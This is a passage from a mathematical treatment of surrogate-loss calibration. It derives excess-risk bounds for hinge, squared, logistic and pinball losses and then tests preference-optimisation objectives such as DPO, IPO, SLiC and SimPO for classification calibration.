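Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, extended this analysis from weighted margin losses to arbitrary losses. He derived bounds both by generalising the method of Bartlett and colleagues and by using Steinwart's calibration functions, and proved that both methods give the same bounds. Scott's definition of calibration requires every prediction of the wrong sign, and also zero, to have a strictly higher surrogate risk than the minimum, whereas Steinwart's requires only that $\delta_{\max}$ be positive. The cost-sensitive 0-1 loss, used as a surrogate for itself, meets Steinwart's definition, as it should, but not Scott's, because Scott counts a prediction of zero as negative, which makes zero optimal wherever a negative prediction is right. The two definitions agree for losses that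 are continuous at zero.

His main application was to a heuristic for unbalanced data, where one label is much rarer than the other. Practitioners had modified boosting methods and support vector machines by multiplying the score by a factor $\gamma$ for one label only, which gives a loss of $\varphi(t)$ for positive labels and $b\,\varphi(-\gamma t)$ for negative ones. Unlike a common factor on all scores, a factor on one label can break calibration. For convex $\varphi$ with a negative slope at zero, Scott proved that the loss is calibrated for the ordinary 0-1 loss if and only if $b = 1/\gamma$.

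For the hinge loss with $\gamma = 2$ and $b = 1$, the inner risk at $\eta = 0.6$ is $0.6(1-t) + 0.4(1+2t) = 1 + 0.2t$ between $t = -\tfrac12$ and $t = 1$. It is lowest at $t = -\tfrac12$, which has the wrong sign. The minimizer is positive only when $\eta$ exceeds two thirds. With $b = \tfrac12$, the inner risk at $\eta = 0.6$ becomes $0.8 - 0.2t$, the minimum moves to $t = 1$, and the calibration function equals 0.2, as for the ordinary hinge loss.

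The correction depends on the loss being convex. For the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{t})$ with the same $\gamma = 2$ and $b=\tfrac12$, Scott found that the prediction switches from negative to positive at $\eta \approx 0.376$. So an input whose label is positive 45% of the time would get a positive prediction, no matter how much data the learner had.

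## From single inputs to guarantees on the whole risk

The calibration function compares two losses at one input, but a developer wants a model that does well on average over all prompts and pairs. A small average excess can hide large errors on a few inputs, so the single-input comparison doesn't carry over to the average automatically. Write

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{L_{\mathrm{tar}}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{L_{\mathrm{tar}}}, \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{L_{\mathrm{sur}}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{L_{\mathrm{sur}}}$$

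for the two excess risks of a predictor $f$, and $e_{\mathrm{tar}}(x)$ and $e_{\mathrm{sur}}(x)$ for its inner excesses at $x$. Both Bayes risks are finite throughout, so each excess risk is the average of the inner excesses. The key inequality now reads $\delta_{\max}(e_{\mathrm{tar}}(x), P(\cdot|x), x) \le e_{\mathrm{sur}}(x)$.

### When convergence carries over

Steinwart first asked when convergence of the surrogate risk to its minimum implies the same for the target risk. The implication holds only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the calibration function is positive at almost every input. To see why, suppose that for some $\varepsilon$ it is zero on 10% of the inputs. Each of these inputs then has predictions with a target excess of at least $\varepsilon$ and a surrogate excess below $1/n$. Let $f_n$ make such a prediction at each of these inputs and come within $1/n$ of the surrogate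 optimum everywhere else. Its surrogate excess risk is at most $1/n$, but its target excess risk never falls below $0.1\,\varepsilon$.

Even when the exact minimisers of the two losses agree, a small surrogate excess does not guarantee a small target excess. *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses* (Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a classifier that may abstain. The target loss is 1 for a wrong answer, $\tfrac14$ for abstaining and 0 for a right answer, so abstaining is best when $\eta$ lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. The surrogate is $(1-yt)^2 + |t|$, and an output of exactly zero means "abstain". Its inner risk, $1 - 2(2\eta-1)t + t^2 + |t|$, is minimised at zero for exactly those values of $\eta$. But at $\eta = \tfrac12$, an output of $0.01$ counts as a positive answer, so its target excess is $\tfrac14$ even though its surrogate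 excess is only 0.0101. A model whose outputs approach zero from above therefore never abstains, however close its surrogate risk comes to the minimum.

The kink at zero causes the problem. Khurana and colleagues prove that agreement of the minimisers is enough for convex, differentiable losses of a single number, if the loss for each label attains its minimum on a bounded set. The logistic loss doesn't meet this last condition because it keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has to be analysed with the calibration function itself.

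In the other direction, suppose that the calibration function is positive almost everywhere and that $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}(f_n)$ tends to zero. This is the average of the inner surrogate excesses, which are nonnegative, so along some subsequence they tend to zero at almost every input. At each such input, the surrogate excess eventually stays below $\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon)$, which keeps the target excess below $\varepsilon$. The target excess therefore tends to zero at almost every input along this subsequence, but its average need not, because the excess could grow without limit on an ever smaller set of inputs. *Surrogate Loss Functions* rules this out by assuming that some function of $x$ with a finite average bounds the inner target excess for every prediction.

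An exercise in the same chapter is to show that the assumption is needed. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, let every label be 0, and take the squared error as the target and the absolute error as the surrogate. A squared error of at least $\varepsilon$ means an absolute error of at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the calibration function is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ at every input. Now let $f_n$ equal $\sqrt n$ on the interval from 0 to $1/n$ and zero elsewhere. Its absolute risk is $1/\sqrt n$, which tends to zero, but its squared risk is 1 for every $n$.

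When the target loss is bounded, a surrogate is calibrated with respect to a set of label distributions if and only if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the target risk to its minimum, for every data distribution whose label distributions at each input belong to that set. This result applies to preference data because the pairwise 0-1 loss never exceeds 1. However, the proof is by contradiction and does not show how small the excess surrogate risk must be to guarantee a given excess target risk.

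### One bound for all distributions

A rate requires more than positivity at each input. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of label distributions that we consider possible, and take the worst case over all of them:

$$\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{Q}) = \inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q},\; x} \delta_{\max}(\varepsilon, Q, x).$$

The surrogate is uniformly calibrated if this is positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$. For the 0-1 loss with two labels, only inputs with $|2\eta - 1| \ge \varepsilon$ matter, because at the others no prediction has a target excess as large as $\varepsilon$. Taking the smallest calibration value over these inputs gives $\varepsilon$ for the hinge loss, $\varepsilon^2$ for the squared loss, and

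$$\tfrac12\big[(1+\varepsilon)\log(1+\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\varepsilon^2$$

for the logistic loss.

Write $\delta(\varepsilon)$ for this worst-case function. At every input $\delta(e_{\mathrm{tar}}(x)) \le e_{\mathrm{sur}}(x)$, and we would like the same inequality for the averages. Jensen's inequality supplies it when $\delta$ is convex, since a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. If $\delta$ is not convex, we replace it by its convex lower envelope $\delta^{**}$, the largest convex function that lies nowhere above it. Then

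$$\delta^{**}\big(\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^{**}(e_{\mathrm{tar}}(x))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(e_{\mathrm{tar}}(x))\big] \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}(f).$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second holds because the envelope lies below $\delta$, and the third follows from averaging the key inequality over the inputs.

A contrived loss from Bartlett and colleagues shows why the convex envelope is needed. The loss is 4 when the margin is negative or zero and 0 when it is positive, except that it is 3 at a margin of $-1$ and 2 at a margin of $1$. With $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$, the smallest surrogate excess of a wrong sign is $\min\{4\theta, (5\theta+1)/2\}$, which is concave and equals $\tfrac43$ at $\theta = \tfrac13$. Suppose a third of the pairs are unanimous, with positive as the right sign, and the rest are exact ties. A model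 that outputs $-1$ on the unanimous pairs and $-2$ on the ties has an excess error rate of $\tfrac13$. Its surrogate excess is 3 on the unanimous pairs and zero on the ties, so the average is 1, which is below the $\tfrac43$ that the concave function would give as a lower bound. The convex envelope is $3\theta$, which equals 1 at $\theta = \tfrac13$.

A mixture of two kinds of input is also the worst case. Every point on the envelope is an average of two points on the original curve, so for any given excess error rate, Bartlett and colleagues can construct a distribution on two inputs that comes arbitrarily close to equality in the bound. For convex margin losses, $\delta$ and $\delta^{**}$ coincide, because the minimal inner risk is a pointwise infimum of linear functions of $\eta$ and therefore concave, which makes $\varphi(0)$ minus it convex.

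The bound also depends on the range of possible target excesses. In the example with absolute and squared error, $\delta(\varepsilon) = \sqrt\varepsilon$. Over all $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the only nonnegative convex function below $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is zero, so the inequality gives no bound on the squared risk, as the counterexample requires. If we clip all predictions to the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the squared error cannot exceed 1. The convex envelope of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 is $\varepsilon$, so the squared risk is at most the absolute risk.

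Applied to the usual margin losses, the theorem gives the following bounds on the excess error rate.

| Surrogate | Bound on $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}$ | $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}} = 0.01$ | $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}} = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Squared | $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Logistic | $\sqrt{2\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}}$ | 0.14 | 0.014 |
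| Exponential, $e^{-yt}$ | $\sqrt{2\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}} - \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}^2}$ | 0.14 | 0.014 |

Wills and colleagues state that, for comparison data, a model's preference accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of its excess logistic risk. The bound holds for every measurable function of the prompt and the two responses. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, an excess logistic risk of 0.01 guarantees an accuracy of at least about 56%, out of a possible 70%.

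A developer can't determine the excess from a training log. In this example the lowest possible logistic risk is the entropy of a 70–30 split, about 0.611, so an excess of 0.01 corresponds to an average loss of 0.621. On real data nobody knows how much of the loss comes from annotator disagreement and how much a better model could eliminate.

### Calibrated, but not uniformly

A bound of this kind requires the worst case of $\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon, Q, x)$ over all $Q$ in $\mathcal{Q}$ to be positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Suppose that some increasing function $\delta$, positive for positive arguments, satisfies $\delta(\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f)) \le \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}(f)$ for all predictors and all data distributions built from $\mathcal{Q}$. These distributions include those that put all their probability on a single input $x$ with some label distribution $Q$ from $\mathcal{Q}$.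 For such a distribution the risks are inner risks, so the inequality holds between inner excesses, and $\delta(\varepsilon)$ can be at most $\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon, Q, x)$. This is true for every $Q$, so $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is at most the worst case over all of them. Since $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is positive, the worst case must be positive too.

For a margin loss and the 0-1 target, calibration and uniform calibration are equivalent. The smallest surrogate excess of a wrong sign is a continuous function of $\eta$, and for a calibrated loss it is zero only at $\eta = \tfrac12$. It therefore has a positive minimum over all inputs with $|2\eta-1| \ge \varepsilon$. We can leave out the remaining inputs because, as a pair approaches a tie, the 0-1 excess of a wrong sign goes to zero along with the surrogate excess.

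The two notions differ if the target gives near-ties the same weight as other pairs. Suppose a developer wants to know the share $D(f)$ of pairs on which the model $f$ disagrees with the majority of annotators, leaving out exact ties and counting a 51–49 split as much as a unanimous one. For the hinge loss, the calibration function is still $|2\eta-1|$, but it now applies for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1. This function is positive at each pair that has a majority, so the hinge loss is calibrated for this target, but the function approaches zero as $\eta$ approaches one half.

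Suppose every pair in a data set has $\eta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1n$. A model that is slightly on the wrong side for every pair disagrees with every majority, even though its hinge excess is only about $2/n$. For each $n$, the bound $D(f) \le \tfrac n2\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{hinge}}(f)$ holds, but the factor $n/2$ grows without limit, so no single bound covers all these data sets. Density level detection has the same difficulty, and Steinwart showed in 2007 that it remains even when the reference distribution and the threshold are known.

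Convergence is still guaranteed on each data distribution, because $D$ never exceeds 1. A short calculation shows what the speed depends on. Choose a cut-off $s$. On pairs with $|2\eta-1| \ge s$, each disagreement costs a hinge excess of at least $s$, so such disagreements make up at most $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{hinge}}/s$ of the data. We give up on the remaining pairs and count them all as wrong:

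$$D(f) \;\le\; \Pr\big(0 < |2\eta-1| < s\big) + \frac{\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{hinge}}(f)}{s}.$$

If 2% of the pairs are closer than 55–45 and the hinge excess is 0.001, setting $s = 0.1$ shows that the model disagrees with the majority on at most 3% of pairs. For any distribution, the first term vanishes as $s$ goes to zero, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly.

An assumption about the data then takes the place of uniform calibration. Steinwart's general inequality allows the calibration function to vary from input to input by a factor $b(x)$, so that $\delta_{\max}(\varepsilon, P(\cdot|x), x) \ge b(x)\,\delta(\varepsilon)$, and requires that $1/b$ be not too large on average. In the example $b = |2\eta-1|$, and if the average of $1/b$ is finite, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

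$$D(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt b}\cdot\sqrt b\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[1/b]}\;\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{hinge}}(f)}.$$

If $1/b$ averages 4 and the hinge excess is 0.0001, at most 2% of the pairs are wrong. If the average of $1/b^p$ is finite for some $p > 1$, the exponent on the hinge excess rises from $\tfrac12$ to $p/(p+1)$. It reaches 1 when $b$ has a positive lower bound, which is uniform calibration again.

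In regression, uniformity can depend on the range of the labels. One example is the loss $-\log\frac{4e^r}{(1+e^r)^2}$ with $r = y - t$, a smooth relative of the absolute loss, when the labels are symmetric around their mean. The loss is strictly convex, so a prediction away from the mean always has a higher expected loss, but far from zero the curve is almost straight. If the labels are $-1$ and $1$ with equal probability, missing the mean by 1 raises the expected loss by 0.19. If they are $-10$ and $10$, the increase is 0.00005. No single positive lower bound on this increase holds for all symmetric distributions, but if the labels lie in a fixed interval, every strictly convex symmetric loss is uniformly calibrated for the mean.

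### Fewer near-ties, better rates

The square-root bounds in the table hold for the least favourable data. For the squared loss and an excess of 0.01, the worst case is a data set in which every pair has $\eta = 0.55$ and the model gets every pair barely wrong. Most data sets aren't like that. If every pair splits 70–30, predicting the wrong sign adds a logistic excess of at least 0.082 on that pair, so a model with an overall excess of 0.01 can be wrong on at most 12% of pairs. Each mistake raises the error rate on its pair by 0.4, so the excess error rate is at most 0.049 and the accuracy is at least 65%, compared with 56% under the general bound.

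To turn this into a rate, we need to measure how common near-ties are. Mammen and Tsybakov introduced the usual condition in 1999: there are constants $C$ and $\beta$ such that

$$\Pr\big(0 < |2\eta - 1| < s\big) \le (Cs)^\beta \qquad \text{for all } s > 0.$$

A larger $\beta$ means fewer near-ties. If the preference probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $C = 1$ and $\beta = 1$.

For the squared loss the argument again splits the pairs at a cut-off $s$. Wrong signs on pairs with $|2\eta-1| < s$ add less than $s$ each to the excess error rate, and these pairs make up at most $(Cs)^\beta$ of the data. On the other pairs, $|2\eta-1|$ is at most $(2\eta-1)^2/s$, and $(2\eta-1)^2$ is the least squared excess that a wrong sign can have. Together,

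$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) \;\le\; C^\beta s^{\beta+1} + \frac{\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sq}}(f)}{s}.$$

A small $s$ makes the first term small and the second large. With $C = 1$, the choice $s = \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sq}}^{1/(\beta+2)}$ makes them equal, and the bound becomes

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sq}}(f)^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}.$$

The exponent is $\tfrac12$ at $\beta = 0$, where the condition imposes no restriction, and $\tfrac23$ at $\beta = 1$, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. In the limit there are no near-ties. For example, if every pair that isn't an exact tie splits at least 70–30, then $|2\eta-1| \le 2.5\,(2\eta-1)^2$ for every pair, and a squared excess of 0.01 means the excess error rate is at most 0.025.

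When preference probabilities are evenly spread, the worst case is a model that is barely wrong on exactly the closest pairs. If it errs wherever $|2\eta-1| < s$, its squared excess is $s^3/3$ and its excess error rate is $s^2/2$. A squared excess of 0.01 then corresponds to an excess error rate of 0.048, about half the general bound of 0.1. For a squared excess of 0.0001, the excess error rate is 0.0022 and the general bound is 0.01. The exponent $\tfrac23$ is therefore the right one for such data, and the improvement over the general bound grows as training reduces the squared excess.

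Bartlett and colleagues prove a version of this result for every classification-calibrated loss, and point out that the learner does not need to know how rare near-ties are. The same training procedure has a better guarantee on data with fewer near-ties. The condition does not improve the bound for the hinge loss, which is already linear. Whether preference data satisfy the condition with a useful $\beta$ depends on how the pairs were chosen. Two samples from the same model may often be about equally good, so a data set of such pairs may have many near-ties.

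### What a better exponent is worth

The losses in the table are on different scales, so the table doesn't show that the hinge loss is the best choice. For example, just switching the logistic loss to base-2 logarithms lowers its bound at an excess of 0.01 from 0.14 to 0.12.

Rescaling does not change the exponent, but a developer also needs to know how fast the surrogate excess falls as the data grow. Suppose that with $n$ examples the hinge excess falls like $1/\sqrt n$ and the squared excess like $1/n$. Both losses then give a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the excess error rate, so the hinge loss no longer has an advantage.

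This case is plausible. Bartlett and colleagues show that a flatter loss has a better bound on the error rate, and that a curved one can be easier to estimate. If the loss is strictly convex and the class of predictors is convex, the variance of the excess loss shrinks as the predictor nears the best one in the class, so the sample average becomes more reliable. But curvature alone doesn't determine which loss is better. *Are Loss Functions All the Same?* compares bounds on the estimation error of several convex losses and favours the hinge loss, whose convergence rate is nearly the same as that of the logistic loss and much better than that of the squared loss. These are upper bounds derived under different assumptions, so it is hard to derive a general ranking from them.

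A loss can also have a linear bound without a kink like the hinge loss's. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs convex smooth losses with linear bounds for a range of discrete targets. It reports that many earlier authors had implied that such losses could not do better than a square-root bound. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) presents another family of smooth losses, with linear bounds for binary classification and for structured prediction, where the output is a composite object such as a sequence.

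With two labels it is easy to see how this can work. Suppose that $\varphi$ is a straight line with slope $-c$ between $-a$ and $a$. On that interval the inner risk is $\varphi(0) - c(2\eta-1)t$, so moving from zero to the end of the interval on the correct side lowers it by $ca|2\eta-1|$. The calibration function is at least that large, and therefore

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}(f)}{ca}.$$

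Outside the interval, the loss can curve smoothly. Bartlett and colleagues listed such a loss in 2006, from distance-weighted discrimination. It equals $1/t$ for margins $t$ above a constant $\gamma$ and continues along the tangent line below, which makes it convex and smooth. By the calculation above, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is at most $\gamma\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{sur}}$. So the square root comes from curvature at zero, near which the squared and logistic losses have their minimisers for near-ties. The drawback of a loss that is linear around zero is that its best prediction jumps from $-a$ or below to $a$ or above as $\eta$ passes one half, so two pairs on either side of a tie get clearly different scores.

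### How close the predictor is to the minimiser

So far only the sign of the prediction has mattered. To use its value, for instance to estimate $\eta$, we need to know whether a small excess risk means the predictor is close to the exact minimiser. Steinwart treats this as another comparison of two losses, the surrogate and a target that measures the distance from the prediction to the nearest minimiser of the surrogate's inner risk. A surrogate calibrated for this target is called self-calibrated.

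Every convex loss is self-calibrated at label distributions for which a minimiser exists, because a convex function rises as soon as it leaves the interval on which it is lowest. So if the minimiser $f^*$ is unique, $f_n$ converges to $f^*$ in probability whenever the risk of $f_n$ converges to its minimum, meaning that the share of inputs on which $f_n$ is off by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. The errors on the remaining inputs can still be so large that the average distance from $f^*$ does not shrink.

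Steinwart and Christmann obtain a stronger result for the pinball loss, which statisticians use to estimate quantiles, in *How SVMs can estimate quantiles and the median*. For a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $\tau$ times the size of the error when the prediction is too low and $1-\tau$ times the size of the error when it is too high. With $\tau = 0.9$, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, and the expected loss is lowest at the value that 90% of the labels don't exceed.

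If the labels have a continuous distribution $Q$ with quantile $t^*$, the excess of a prediction that is too high by $\varepsilon$ is

$$\int_0^\varepsilon Q\big((t^*, t^*+s)\big)\,ds,$$

and the formula for one that is too low is the mirror image. As with the absolute loss, which is twice the pinball loss at $\tau = \tfrac12$, the excess depends on how many labels lie near the target value. If the density near the quantile is at least $c$, an error of $\varepsilon$ costs at least $c\varepsilon^2/2$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is small. There is no positive lower bound over all distributions, since $c$ can be arbitrarily small, but one fixed $c$ for all inputs is enough for a rate. Once the excess risk is small enough,

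$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f^*(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pin}}(f)}{c}}.$$

If labels are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, their density is 1, and predictions with an excess pinball risk of 0.005 are within 0.1 of the quantile on average. Steinwart and Christmann also allow $c$ to vary with the input, if $1/c$ isn't too large on average, but the guarantee then uses a weaker measure of distance. Normal, Student's $t$ and logistic distributions all have the required density around their quantiles.

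Their other example is less encouraging. Support vector regression commonly uses the loss $\max(0, |y-t|-\epsilon)$, which ignores errors smaller than $\epsilon$. For symmetric labels with a continuous distribution, they show that the median is its only minimiser if there are labels near the two points at distance $\epsilon$ from the median. Otherwise, other predictions may minimise it too. For example, if all labels lie between $-1$ and $1$ and $\epsilon$ is 2, every prediction between $-1$ and $1$ has zero loss, so the loss gives no information about where the median is.

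With preference data, the goal is to estimate the preference probability $\eta$. Under the squared loss, the inner excess is exactly $(t-(2\eta-1))^2$, so the loss is uniformly self-calibrated without any assumption on the data. The natural estimate of $\eta$ is $(1+f)/2$, and its mean squared error is a quarter of the excess risk. For example, an excess risk of 0.01 gives a root-mean-square error of 0.05.

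Under the logistic loss the estimate is $\sigma(f)$, and the excess risk is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence computed earlier. For two labels, Pinsker's inequality states that this divergence is at least twice the squared difference of the probabilities. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - \sigma(f))^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{log}}(f),$$

half of what *Surrogate Loss Functions* derives by a direct calculation. An excess of 0.01 limits the typical error to 0.07. The bound on the error rate follows from this as well. When the model has the wrong sign, its estimate lies on the other side of one half from $\eta$, so $|2\eta-1|$ is at most $2|\eta-\sigma(f)|$. Averaging gives

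$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\,|\eta-\sigma(f)| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{log}}(f)} = \sqrt{2\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{log}}(f)},$$

the same bound as in the table. A developer who trains with the logistic loss thus gets the order of the pairs as a by-product of accurate probabilities.

Accurate log-odds are harder to guarantee. If $\eta = 0.99$, a model that estimates 0.975 has log-odds of 3.7 where the true value is 4.6, yet this adds only 0.006 to the excess risk. The same error in the log-odds at $\eta = 0.5$ adds 0.10. At $\eta = 1$ the loss has no finite minimiser. In a reward model trained with this loss, differences between scores represent log-odds, so a small excess risk constrains the size of a large difference much less than it constrains the probability implied by that difference.

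## Which preference losses pass the test on a single pair

The calibration function of a margin loss depends only on the function $\varphi$ that the loss applies to the margin. So to test the losses that developers use on language models, we only need to find $\varphi$ in each training objective.

### The objectives as margin losses

As before, the input is the prompt together with both responses. The margin is then $A f(x,y,y')$, where $f$ may be any function of all three. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that, with this margin, several published objectives differ only in their choice of $\varphi$.

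Papers usually write these losses as $\varphi(f(x,y_w,y_l))$, with the winner first. If $f$ is unrestricted, a predictor can achieve almost no logistic loss without learning anything, by outputting a large positive number for every input, so the order of the two responses must not depend on the label. This problem does not arise when $f$ is a difference of two scores, because such an $f$ changes sign when the responses are swapped.

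Most of the objectives use the difference of two log-ratios,

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

DPO applies the logistic loss to $f = \beta\rho$. The loss of IPO (identity preference optimisation), as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write it, is

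$$\Big(\rho(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. Multiplying by $4\tau^2$ doesn't move the minimum and gives $(2\tau\rho - 1)^2$, which is the squared loss $\varphi(t) = (1-t)^2$ with $f = 2\tau\rho$. Tang and colleagues write $\beta$ for $2\tau$, while Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, keep a gap of one half, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 in one paper's IPO is not a $\beta$ of 0.1 in another's.

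SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-\beta\rho)$. Its first version compared the policy's probabilities, and a later refinement divided them by the reference model's.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) has no reference model. Its score for a response is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, and its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big),$$

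where $|y|$ is the length of the response. The constant $\gamma$ is what *SimPO* (2024) calls a "target reward margin". In margin form the loss is $\varphi(t) = \log(1+e^{\gamma - t})$, a logistic loss shifted to the right by $\gamma$.

Tang and colleagues also list three losses from the older literature that had no counterpart among preference methods when they wrote: the exponential loss $e^{-t}$, the squared hinge loss $\max(0,1-t)^2$ and the Savage loss $1/(1+e^t)^2$.

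### What lies outside the loss

Zhao and colleagues sort the differences between about ten methods into seven components: the function $\varphi$, the margin $\gamma$, length normalisation, the reference policy, a scaling factor that varies with the context, rejection sampling and an added fine-tuning term.

Length normalisation and the reference policy determine which $f$ a given policy produces. They affect what a correct sign means, but not whether $\varphi$ is calibrated. The policy in the earlier example gives the better response a probability of 2% and the worse one 10%, where the reference model gave them 1% and 20%. It orders the pair correctly under DPO's score, but not under the score in the first version of SLiC, which compares raw probabilities. Under SimPO's score, the order depends on length. If the better response has ten tokens and the worse one five, the average log-probabilities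 per token are $-0.39$ and $-0.46$ and the order is correct, but if the lengths are exchanged it is wrong.

Rejection sampling changes which pairs the model is trained on, which doesn't affect calibration at a single input. A positive scaling factor that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the sign of the best prediction.

SimPO's margin $\gamma$ is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues argue that it acts as a reference policy under which the preferred response always leads by the same amount. For this test, however, it belongs to $\varphi$, because SimPO subtracts $\gamma$ from the winner's lead whichever response won, whereas an ordinary reference model's contribution depends on the two responses and not on the label.

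Only the fine-tuning term can undo calibration. SLiC's original objective includes such a term, as do CPO and ORPO, which use no reference model. In ORPO, the term is the negative log-probability of the winning response, averaged over its tokens. A fine-tuning term depends on a response's probability rather than on $f$, so the full objective is no longer a margin loss.

Suppose we add this term to the reference-normalised hinge loss for a prompt with only two possible answers, each one token long. 70% of annotators prefer the first answer, and the reference model already gives it a probability of 90%. The hinge loss alone pushes the first answer's probability above 90%. The fine-tuning term alone is lowest at 70%, because it fits how often each answer wins. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, the slope of the sum with respect to the policy's log-odds is $(\pi - 0.7) - 0.1 \times 0.4$, where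 $\pi$ is the probability of the first answer. The slope is zero at $\pi = 0.74$, so the optimal policy gives the preferred answer less probability than the reference model does, and $f$ has the wrong sign. The term may still be worth having, since CPO and ORPO rely on it for regularisation, but a guarantee for the preference loss does not extend to the sum.

### The slope at zero

Checking whether a convex loss is calibrated doesn't require computing the calibration function. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex $\varphi$ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

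The earlier calculation covers negative $\varphi'(0)$. If $\varphi'(0)$ is positive, the inner risk falls as the prediction moves from zero towards the wrong sign. If $\varphi'(0)$ is zero, $\varphi$ has its minimum at zero because $\varphi$ is convex, so an undecided prediction is optimal for every $\eta$.

That leaves the case of a kink. Let $a$ be the slope of $\varphi$ just left of zero and $b$ the larger slope just right of it. As the prediction moves away from zero, the inner risk changes at the rate

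$$\eta b - (1-\eta)a \ \text{ to the right}, \qquad (1-\eta)b - \eta a \ \text{ to the left}.$$

At $\eta = \tfrac12$ both rates equal $(b-a)/2$, which is positive, and they stay positive for $\eta$ near $\tfrac12$. The best prediction is therefore zero for a range of pairs that are not ties. For the loss that Bartlett and colleagues built from two exponentials, with slopes of $-2$ and $-1$ at zero, the range runs from $\eta = \tfrac13$ to $\eta = \tfrac23$.

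All six losses are convex and differentiable at zero with negative slopes, so all six pass. The slopes at zero are $-\tfrac12$ for DPO, $-2$ for IPO, $-1$ for SLiC, $-\sigma(\gamma)$ for SimPO, $-1$ for the exponential loss and $-2$ for the squared hinge. SLiC's hinge has a kink at a margin of 1, but this doesn't affect its derivative at zero. Tang and colleagues apply a version of the theorem that assumes a continuous derivative everywhere, which the hinge lacks, but the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires a derivative only at zero and so covers SLiC as well.

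The position of the kink matters for an argument in *RePO* (2025). *RePO* recommends a hinge-type loss because it is the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds the 0-1 loss. *RePO* proves that the logistic loss is not this envelope and concludes that only the hinge-type loss inherits the optimum of the 0-1 loss.

On an interval from $-a$ to $b$ that contains zero, the envelope is $\max(0, -t/a)$. (On the whole real line it is the zero function.) This envelope has its kink at zero and fails the test. If 90% of annotators prefer the first response, its inner risk is proportional to $0.9\max(0,-t) + 0.1\max(0,t)$, which is lowest at $t=0$. A model that gives every response the same score would have zero loss. When the label is certain, the envelope has the same minimisers as the 0-1 loss, apart from the point zero, but calibration concerns mixtures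 of labels. A hinge-type preference loss is calibrated because the loss begins at a positive margin, and the envelope property contributes nothing to that.

The Savage loss needs separate treatment. Tang and colleagues include it in a table of convex losses, but it isn't convex, since it levels off at 1 for large negative margins. For a loss that isn't convex, a negative slope at zero proves nothing, because a second and deeper minimum may lie on the wrong side. Here the inner risk can be computed directly. With $q = \sigma(t)$ it equals

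$$\eta(1-q)^2 + (1-\eta)q^2 = (q-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta).$$

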